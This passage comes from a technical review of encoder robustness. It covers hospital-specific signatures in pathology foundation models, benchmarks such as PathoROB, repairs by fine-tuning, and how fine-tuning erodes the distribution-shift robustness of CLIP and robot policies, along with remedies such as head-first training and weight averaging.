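Two other studies followed explanations over time, though neither compared several heads on one encoder. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested whether an old model's explanation still fitted later models retrained on newer data. The old explanation fitted the later models much less well than their own explanations did, but the gap stayed about the same over four periods. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), an early draft, reports that the attributions of text classifiers change during fine-tuning but often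 settle before accuracy peaks. If both results hold more widely, developers should produce new explanations after any retraining, however small, but may not need to wait until training ends.

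## Hospital signatures in pathology models

Kauffmann and colleagues used an attribution method to help find an encoder that grouped chest X-rays partly by their source. Pathology has much better evidence on how such a flaw spreads from an encoder to its applications, because researchers have compared up to 20 encoders on the same tissue images from many hospitals.

To make a digital slide, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts a thin slice, then stains and scans it. Laboratories differ at every step. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients in Dutch hospitals, the images from Utrecht are visibly more purple than those from Radboud University Medical Center. Scanners also differ in optics, resolution and image compression. Together these differences form a hospital signature, which is unrelated to the patient's disease.

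A slide can contain billions of pixels, so software divides it into small tiles. The encoder turns each tile into an embedding, and a head either classifies single tiles or combines all the embeddings from a slide into one answer. Developers train pathology encoders mostly on unlabelled tiles. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026) that this training rewards an encoder for capturing any pattern that recurs in the data, whether it comes from the cells or the scanner.

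### How a classifier comes to use the signature

A hospital signature in the embedding does harm only if the head uses it. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested when this happens. They trained linear heads on nine encoders to separate tumour tiles from normal ones, using Camelyon slides from two hospitals. Every training set had 15,000 tiles of each kind, but the mix of hospitals ranged from an even split within each kind to one hospital supplying all the tumour tiles and the other all the normal ones. The test set reversed this last arrangement.

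With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. When hospital and diagnosis coincided in the training data, it fell below 50%, and for some encoders below 20%. The head can fit such data by learning either one, so the result shows that the hospital was easier to read from the embeddings than the tumour. Few real data sets are this extreme, and the reversed test set makes the drop as large as possible. But accuracy had already dropped substantially when five in six tumour tiles came from the same hospital.

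The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts every image's colours to match a common reference. It raised accuracy on the unbalanced sets, but a head trained on the most extreme set still did worse than guessing. For most encoders, a linear classifier could still identify the hospital from the normalised Camelyon tiles more than 97% of the time. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) similarly reports that, with one common normalisation method, several encoders had an AUROC near 0, an almost perfectly reversed ranking, when hospital and label coincided in training.

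### The 2025 robustness index

These experiments require a new head for every training set. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure that needs only the embeddings. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and computed

R = (neighbours with the same tissue class) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

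adding up both counts over all tiles before dividing. If 30 of a tile's 50 neighbours share its class and 40 share its hospital, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75, so the hospital has more influence than the tissue on which tiles are close together.

They tested ten encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. The tiles covered five cancer types and five hospitals. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.20. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. In this data set, two random tiles are as likely to share a cancer type as a hospital (21% in both cases), so an encoder with random embeddings would score about 1. That baseline would change with different numbers of cancer types or hospitals.

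All ten encoders represented the hospital strongly. A linear classifier identified it from Phikon-v2 embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues also traced individual errors with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common class among its neighbours, so they could see which images had caused a wrong answer. They used only breast and colon cancer, because all five centres had supplied tiles of both. If the hospital did not matter, one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest misleading neighbours.

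### PathoROB

Several of the same researchers then built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, described in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, June 2026). PathoROB covers 20 encoders, 28 biological classes, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 tiles. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, which develops its own pathology encoders.

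PathoROB's robustness index has the same name as the earlier one but a different definition. It uses only two kinds of neighbour. Let SO be the number with the same class but another hospital, and OS the number with another class but the same hospital. Then

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

again with both counts added up over all tiles. The index runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where the tissue does. Neighbours that share both properties say nothing about which one brought them close, so PathoROB leaves them out, whereas the earlier index counts them above and below the line.

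Scores on the two indices therefore cannot be compared, because the same 50 neighbours give very different values. In the example, 30 share the class and 40 share the hospital, so at least 20 must share both. If 25 do, 5 share only the class and 15 share only the hospital, and the PathoROB index is 5/20 = 0.25, compared with 0.75 on the other index. With other overlaps, the PathoROB index could be anywhere from 0 to 0.33. PathoROB also excludes tiles from the same slide and chooses the number of neighbours separately for each data set.

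All 20 encoders had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, where many of the researchers work, says the hospital an image came from could be predicted from the encoders' embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. Ebbert and Della Corte report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) that the robustness index in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

#### From the index to wrong diagnoses

To measure the consequences, PathoROB trained linear heads on data in which hospital and class were increasingly linked. It measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when one fully determines the other. With two hospitals and two classes of equal size, V is the difference between the hospitals' shares of tumour tiles. If 83% of tiles from one hospital and 17% from the other show tumour, V is about 0.67. The test set stayed balanced, so any loss of accuracy came from the link in the training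 data. In one case, a head confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that had supplied mostly healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues repeated this experiment with 20 encoders on three of PathoROB's data sets. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each head lost, because on a two-way task a fall from 60% to 50% removes all of it, while a fall from 95% to 79% removes only about a third. Heads lost less when their encoder had a higher PathoROB index, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. On hospitals absent from the head's training data, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.84. The index therefore predicts fairly well, before anyone has built an application, which encoders' heads will lose the most accuracy.

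The signature also affects the diagnosis of whole slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained slide classifiers for skin, breast and lung cancer on six encoders. In most combinations, balanced accuracy fell considerably as V rose. The head also made some difference. The simpler of two common ways to combine tile embeddings did better on average for five of the six encoders, and its average advantage across all six was 1.18 points.

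#### Correction after the fact

Developers can try to remove the signature without changing the encoder, using stain normalisation on the images or batch correction on the embeddings. A batch correction method such as ComBat estimates how each hospital shifts and rescales the embeddings, then reverses those changes. In the PathoROB study, such corrections considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte reported that performance still dropped across medical centres when both kinds of correction were used together.

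Carretero and colleagues had less success with ComBat. They scored each classifier by its average accuracy over the whole range of V. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, head and data set, though the average change was small (−0.63 points). It raised the score in nine of twelve combinations on Camelyon slides but lowered it in eleven of twelve on TCGA breast cancer slides. A likely difficulty is that when most tumours come from one hospital, the average difference between hospitals is partly a difference between tumour and normal tissue, so correcting for the hospital can also remove information about the tumour.

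Training the head on more varied data may also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026), a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness to stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### Repairing the encoder by fine-tuning

A repaired encoder could help every application at once. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, applied one fine-tuning method to ten encoders in July 2026. They then tested each encoder before and after on PathoROB and on three collections of ordinary tasks:

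- HEST asks a head to predict gene activity from tiles in nine settings, and the score is the correlation with measured values.
- Patho-Bench contains tasks on whole slides, such as predicting mutations, tumour grade and survival. The researchers used 63 of them.
- THUNDER ranks encoders on six kinds of test with tiles. The score is the sum of the six ranks among all 20 versions, so lower is better.

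| Encoder | PathoROB index | HEST | Patho-Bench | THUNDER rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 26 → 20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.395 → 0.417 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 70 → 34 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.415 → 0.429 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 68 → 41 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 54.0 → 55.8 | 40 → 29 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 43 → 32 |
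| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 0.405 → 0.406 | 56.2 → 57.1 | 60 → 60 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 0.388 → 0.410 | 54.5 → 56.7 | 78 → 52 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 0.396 → 0.408 | 56.7 → 56.9 | 61 → 65 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 97 → 83 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 0.366 → 0.383 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 83 → 81 |

The PathoROB index rose for every encoder, and the mean went from 0.72 to 0.87. Average results on the ordinary tasks also improved, except for GenBio-PathFM on HEST and for AquaViT and H0-mini on THUNDER.

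The repair also worked on hospitals left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers sorted Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles from five hospitals into clusters, then measured how closely the clusters matched the hospital and whether a tile contained tumour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, the match was 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with the tumour label. After fine-tuning, it was 0.01 with the hospital and 0.67 with the tumour label.

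In H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed mostly to shift all the embeddings in the same direction, which a simple correction might undo. But the fine-tuned encoder could match images of the same tissue from different scanners about eight layers earlier than the original, and more accurately at the final layer. Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only the final embeddings is not enough. Their layer-by-layer test is consistent with that conclusion, but it does not directly compare fine-tuning with correcting the final embeddings.

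The gains on ordinary tasks are smaller than the paper's overall performance gain of 43%, which is based on ranks. Encoders with similar scores can easily swap ranks. The average score rose from 0.398 to 0.411 on HEST and from 54.9 to 56.6 on Patho-Bench. UNI2-h's THUNDER rank sum improved mainly because its probabilities were better calibrated and it was more resistant to adversarial examples. Its scores on three of the other four tests fell slightly.

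The four researchers also have a commercial interest, since they all work at Waiv, which describes its business as AI-powered digital pathology for cancer medicine (Waiv, 2026). The company has released the repaired versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, so others can test those two, but as of September 2026 the paper did not explain how the fine-tuning worked or what data it used.

#### An open version of the repair

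A second group, Sophont, has since published a method in full, with similar results, in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Sophont also builds pathology encoders. The training data cover 46 types of human tissue, each prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Each of the 91 combinations of stain and scanner has tiles from the same 16,278 locations.

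1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations. This gives 900 pairs of tiles.
2. Take a tile from the first combination and compare its embedding with those of all 900 tiles from the second.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the tile from the same location scores highest.
4. Repeat for every tile, in both directions.

In its basic form, the loss for tile i is

L_i = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)],

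where s_ij is the cosine similarity between tile i and candidate j, and τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the signature cannot help the encoder to pick the right one. The method trains small added matrices with less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder, and the selected versions needed only 100 to 200 training steps.

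The PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index to decide when to stop training. Average scores on HEST and on 38 slide tasks, which they did not use for that decision, also rose for every encoder.

Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders. On one set of TCGA images, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each site code belongs to a single combination of institution and cancer type, so an encoder that ignores the signature loses a clue that helps only on these images. But the tiles with different stains came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which are not identical, so the training could also have taught the encoder to ignore real biological differences. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.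 A hospital that plans to replace an encoder would need to test the replacement on its own tasks.

### Images that an average hides

An average index can rise while many images remain closer to tissue of a different class from the same hospital than to tissue of their own class from another hospital. Grisi and colleagues showed in July 2026 that PathoROB's index can miss these cases. On Camelyon, it considers only 11 neighbours per tile, and most of them don't count because they share both the tile's class and its hospital. Depending on the encoder, only 10 to 46% of tiles had any neighbour that counted. The score left out the rest, so the index compared encoders on different sets of tiles.

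Their alternative gives every tile a score. Let a be the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same class from another hospital, and b the average distance to the five nearest tiles with another class from the same hospital. The margin is

(b − a) / (b + a).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital matters more than the tissue for that tile.

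No encoder was uniformly robust. On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 encoders had a positive median margin, but the share of tiles with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20, but 12.9% of tiles were at or below zero for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. Even on the two data sets where typical margins were higher, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin for every encoder.

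Grisi and colleagues tested only original encoders. The fine-tuned versions may have far fewer such tiles, but their higher average index does not establish this. The average would also matter less to a hospital than whether the remaining tiles are concentrated in a particular disease or group of patients.

A weak signature also does not guarantee accurate predictions. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on tiles from nine prostate biopsies, all from one institution. Tiles were easiest to trace to their biopsy with HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue. But HistoEncoder also graded tiles from new biopsies most accurately, at 59.7%, compared with 47.2% for Virchow2. Nine biopsies are too few to rank encoders, but the results show that an encoder can strongly represent both the source and the disease.

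### Whether scale helps

Larger encoders with more training data might learn to separate tissue from hospital signatures without any repair. The PathoROB study gives some support for this. Larger models trained on more diverse data were more robust, as were those trained on images with text, and robustness had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. Comparisons within families of encoders are less consistent. The table uses the median margins that Grisi and colleagues measured on Camelyon.

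| Encoders | Training slides | Parameters | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 1.5 million → 3.1 million | 632 million, both | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| UNI → UNI2-h | 100,000 → over 350,000 | 307 → 681 million | −0.03 → 0.04 |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 6,000 → 58,000 | 86 → 307 million | −0.20 → −0.21 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | over 1 million, both | 86 → 307 million | −0.09 → −0.44 |
| H0-mini → H-optimus-0 | 6,093 → 500,000 | 86 million → 1.1 billion | 0.17 → 0.05 |

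Phikon-v2 was trained on almost ten times as many slides as Phikon but was no more robust. H0-mini was trained to imitate the much larger H-optimus-0 and was more robust than that model on all three data sets. The paired models also differ in training method and data variety, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, but they show that a developer cannot assume the larger encoder is more robust.

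*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that encoders trained on more than 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer at judging whether tissue images from different sources were similar. This suggests that performance may depend more on the training objective than on the number of tiles. CONCH fits this explanation. It learned from images with captions, which usually describe the tissue and not the scanner. With only 86 million parameters, it matched the median margin of Virchow2, an encoder seven times its size.

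## Robustness to changed data, before and after fine-tuning

A change of hospital is one kind of distribution shift. Researchers have studied other kinds for longer in ordinary images, where a classifier trained on photographs might be given sketches, unusual camera angles or different backgrounds. These are natural shifts, unlike perturbations designed to cause errors. If an encoder stays accurate under natural shifts, the applications built on it might too. But developers often fine-tune the encoder first, which can remove much of this robustness.

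### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ordinary data are usually more accurate on shifted data as well, so shifted accuracy alone does not show which model is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to correct for this. Researchers fit a curve β to many standard models, which predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on ordinary data. The effective robustness of a model f is

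ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

If models with 75% ordinary accuracy usually score 50% on shifted data and this one scores 60%, its effective robustness is 10 points.

For models trained on ImageNet, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust multimodal models have outlier features and encode more concepts*, fitted the curve as a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)):

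logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.76 · logit(ordinary accuracy) − 1.49.

The shifted accuracy is an average over five test sets: new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's (ImageNetV2), art and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches, objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet), and photographs that an earlier network misclassified (ImageNet-A). By this line, a standard model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should average about 34% on the five sets.

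A method can raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy, because that lowers the predicted shifted accuracy. The 2020 paper therefore also uses relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, and considers a method useful only if both measures are positive. Effective robustness also requires models with a range of ordinary accuracies. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared blood-cell encoders that all scored between 98 and 99.7% on ordinary data. With so little spread, the fitted line was unreliable, and ranking the encoders on the shifted data was more informative.

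### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model with substantial effective robustness on all of these test sets. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image without any fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. It does this by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", whose embedding best matches the image's. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only 6.

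CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes:

- **Amount of data.** Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a data set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Captions.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models with this text and others with class labels, and both kinds fell close to the same line.
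- **Wording of the test captions.** More than a hundred variations changed CLIP's accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing in random guesses would produce.
- **Training loss.** CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.
- **Choice of images.** The researchers trained an encoder on about 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it with class names found in some of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on shifted data. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

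Fang and colleagues concluded that the varied training images were the main cause of the robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to use web images that nobody had labelled.

Varied training data could help because it teaches a model more general features, or because it includes images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguished between these explanations for drawings, paintings and other renditions. They built a classifier to sort web images by style and found that at least 7.9% of a typical CLIP training set were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on the same number of images, 13 million of them renditions.

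| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs had less than half the accuracy on renditions, and the relative loss was about the same with 4 to 57 million training images. Photographs helped a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. For shifts from one kind of photograph to another, the photograph-only model was as robust as the others. CLIP's robustness to sketches therefore came mostly from training on sketches, although these experiments cover only one architecture and one way of dividing images into styles.

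### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered effective robustness in all 12 CLIP models that Crabbé and colleagues tested. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version, it fell from 31 points to 14, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet from scratch had only 2. Fine-tuning also removed a pattern found in the original model, in which a few numbers in each embedding were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues could delete the 80% of directions that the classifier used least without losing much robustness, so it seems to depend on a small part of the embedding.

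*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explained how fine-tuning can do this damage. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts with random weights, so its early predictions are poor. The large errors change the encoder φ as well as the head, but only in the directions in which the training data vary.

Suppose the encoder computes one feature, φ(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, and the correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂). In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

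If developers train only the head, v becomes 2 and the model is right for every input. If they train everything from v = 0.5, v and b₁ both change, while b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ never contributes to an error. Training ends when v · b₁ = 2, which with small steps happens at v ≈ 1.29 and b₁ ≈ 1.55. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 1.29 instead of 2, because the head adjusted to a feature whose weight on x₁ had changed and whose weight on x₂ had not.

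### Training the head first

The example also suggests a remedy. If v starts at 2, no error remains to distort the feature. Head-first training therefore has two steps:

1. Keep φ fixed and train only the head.
2. Starting from that head, train the head and φ together.

Kumar and colleagues compared three methods on ten shifts, including new animal breeds, satellite images from other continents, and sketches.

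| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning, which trains the whole model at once, beat training the head alone on only two of the ten shifts. In both, the new images closely resembled the old ones. Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

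They also measured how far the embeddings moved on one data set. Full fine-tuning moved the embeddings of ordinary images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Head-first training moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is better evidence that a good starting head protects φ. The method depends on φ being good to begin with. With a weaker pretrained encoder, full fine-tuning could do better on shifted data than training the head alone.

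However, a randomly initialized head cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. CLIP can lose robustness even when fine-tuning starts with an already accurate head built from its caption embeddings.

### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP from such a head. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, also has two steps:

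1. Fine-tune the model as usual, which changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. Replace every weight with a mixture of its old and new values, θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

With α = 0.5, this is a plain average. The result is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no more compute. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model on ImageNet and on the same five shifted test sets. The values in the last column come from the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted.

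| Version | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Approximate effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 38 points |
| Only the head fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% | 27 points |
| Everything fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 21 points |
| Average of old and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% | 28 points |

Averaging gave the highest accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted data. It did not restore all of the original model's effective robustness, because that is measured against the accuracy expected on shifted data, which rises with ImageNet accuracy. For most applications, the gain in accuracy matters more than the remaining loss of effective robustness.

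Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning started from the original weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starts normally gives a model that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues also found that the original and fine-tuned models make different mistakes, and that the original is more confident on shifted data while the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet. When only the head changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores, so the averaged model tends to give the more confident version's answer.

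Ordinary test data could not have revealed the loss of robustness. In one comparison, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet, but by up to 8 points on shifted data. A developer who tunes a model using only ordinary data may therefore choose a fragile version without noticing.

### Newer encoders and language models

Weight averaging still works well on newer image encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that SigLIP2 fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 82.8% accuracy on ordinary images and averaged 60.5% across four distribution shifts. Weight averaging raised these figures to 84.8% and 72.8%. A method that uses a sparse autoencoder to restrain fine-tuning did slightly better. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026)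 reports that fine-tuning a large CLIP-type model on one bird collection made it worse on other birds, and that weight averaging recovered much of the loss. One score on these held-out birds rose from 71.6 to 82.3, with no loss on the training collection.

Small data sets are more of a problem. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight altered versions of ImageNet and tested them on the other seven. For a model pretrained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the other sets by an average of 1.3 points, head-first training by 2.3 and weight averaging by 3.6. Both remedies helped, although ordinary fine-tuning had not lowered this model's average accuracy on those sets.

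CLIP models pretrained on 400 million or 2 billion images were the most robust before fine-tuning, but lost so much robustness during it that they ended up below models pretrained on less data. This did not happen with 100 million pretraining images. For the largest collection, training only the head worked best. All of these models already had a head trained on ImageNet, which is further evidence that a random head is not the only cause of lost robustness. A developer with little data cannot assume that the most robust encoder will give the most robust application.

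Full fine-tuning can fail when data is scarce, even without a severe shift. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained DINOv3 encoders for image forensics on 5,123 images. The small and medium-sized encoders reached average F1 scores of only 0.221 and 0.110 when fully fine-tuned. Training small added matrices instead worked better, probably because it left more of the pretrained encoder intact. But fine-tuning can increase robustness when that is its purpose, as Filiot and colleagues showed with pathology encoders.

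There is less evidence for language models, and it concerns a different benefit. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied weight averaging to Gemma-2-2B after training it on reasoning problems. The averaged model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in several attempts, and it needed less data in later reinforcement learning. Averaging seems to have preserved variety in the model's answers, which may help under distribution shift, but this experiment did not test that.

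### Robot policies

A vision-language-action policy is a model fine-tuned to turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained one such policy, Pi0, on simulated tasks one after another. To prevent forgetting, they mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into each new round of training. This worked under ordinary conditions, with average success on earlier tasks changing by less than 4 points in all four groups of tasks.

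The researchers then repeated the tests with changes to the lighting, background, camera angle, object layout, starting position, wording of the instruction or sensor noise. Success on each earlier task fell from its level just after training on that task, by averages of 40, 48, 42 and 16 points in the four groups, and often reached almost zero after one or two further tasks. The last drop is smaller because success in that group was low from the start. The stored examples all came from ordinary conditions, so they protected performance only under those conditions.

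The part of the model that generates movements changed most during training. The vision encoder's embeddings changed little, and only slightly more for altered scenes than for ordinary ones, so the encoder was not the main problem. Ruiz and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the position of the object the robot was handling. Probes trained on ordinary scenes failed on altered ones, but probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the information, so the policy still represented the object's position, but in a different form. This resembles the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described, although the experiment does not show that the mismatch caused the policy's failures.

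Other studies of robot policies support the same remedies, but give less detail about how much each contributes. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning substantially improved success under shift and preserved general skills. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, kept one vision encoder frozen beside a trainable one and found better robustness to visual changes. They also changed the format of the actions and added other training data, so the frozen encoder may not account for all of the improvement. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) found that training only on robot actions gradually erased structure that Pi0 had inherited from pretraining.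 Policies did better under shift when this structure was better preserved, but this is only an association.

How well a monitor detects a policy's failures can also depend on the type of shift. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, and the policy OpenVLA succeeded in 17 of 100 attempts, down from 57 with unaltered images. A probe trained to detect approaching failure under this shift had an AUROC of 0.972 on the same shift, but only 0.689 when the image was displaced. They also report no failures in 100 attempts with altered colours, which is hard to interpret as robustness because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images.

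### How well pretraining matches the task

Protecting φ during fine-tuning helps little if φ does not suit the task. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (January 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues compared two models for prostate MRI scans. ProFound had learned by filling in hidden parts of scans, and ProViCNet by contrastive learning guided by lesions that biopsies had confirmed. The researchers adapted both models to five tasks: grading suspicious scans, outlining lesions, sharpening scans, correcting distortion and converting one type of scan into another.

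They measured the match between pretraining and task by how much fine-tuning changed the embeddings. For embeddings a from before and b from after, the measure was

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b),

where k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²) is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. If fine-tuning changes nothing, the result is 0.

Smaller changes went with larger improvements over a model designed for the task, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. ProFound did best at repairing images, which resembles its pretraining. It improved on the specialised model by 20.7% in correcting distortion and 15.9% in sharpening. Pretraining hardly helped with grading scans, where ProFound scored 0.634 and the same network trained from scratch scored 0.620. ProViCNet showed the opposite pattern, matching best for outlining lesions and worst for correcting distortion.

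This supports the idea that no single form of pretraining suits every task, but the study is small and measures performance gains, not robustness. Developers can also calculate the match only after fine-tuning, so they cannot use it to choose a model in advance. The paper also describes ProFound's encoder as frozen during fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the large changes it reports in that encoder's embeddings.

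### Features that pretraining does not learn

An encoder can lack a useful feature even when its pretraining data included the task. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) gives a simple example in which two features, φ₁ and φ₂, describe four groups of inputs. The groups at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to the positive class, and those at (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the negative class.

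No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the smallest group. If that group is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ is above 0.5" classifies all the others correctly without using φ₂. Training tends to discard features that do not reduce the error further, so the encoder may keep only φ₁. If a later application has to separate both positive groups from the group at (0, 1), no single cut-off on φ₁ will work, because the positive groups lie at 1 and −1 and the negative group lies between them at 0. A cut-off on φ₂ would have separated them.

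To test whether real networks also miss features, Yang and colleagues trained four image networks on ImageNet for 100,000 steps each, from different random weights. They joined the four embeddings and trained a linear head on the result. For comparison, they trained a single network for 450,000 steps.

| Encoder | ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 450,000 steps | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
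| Four networks, 100,000 steps each | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |

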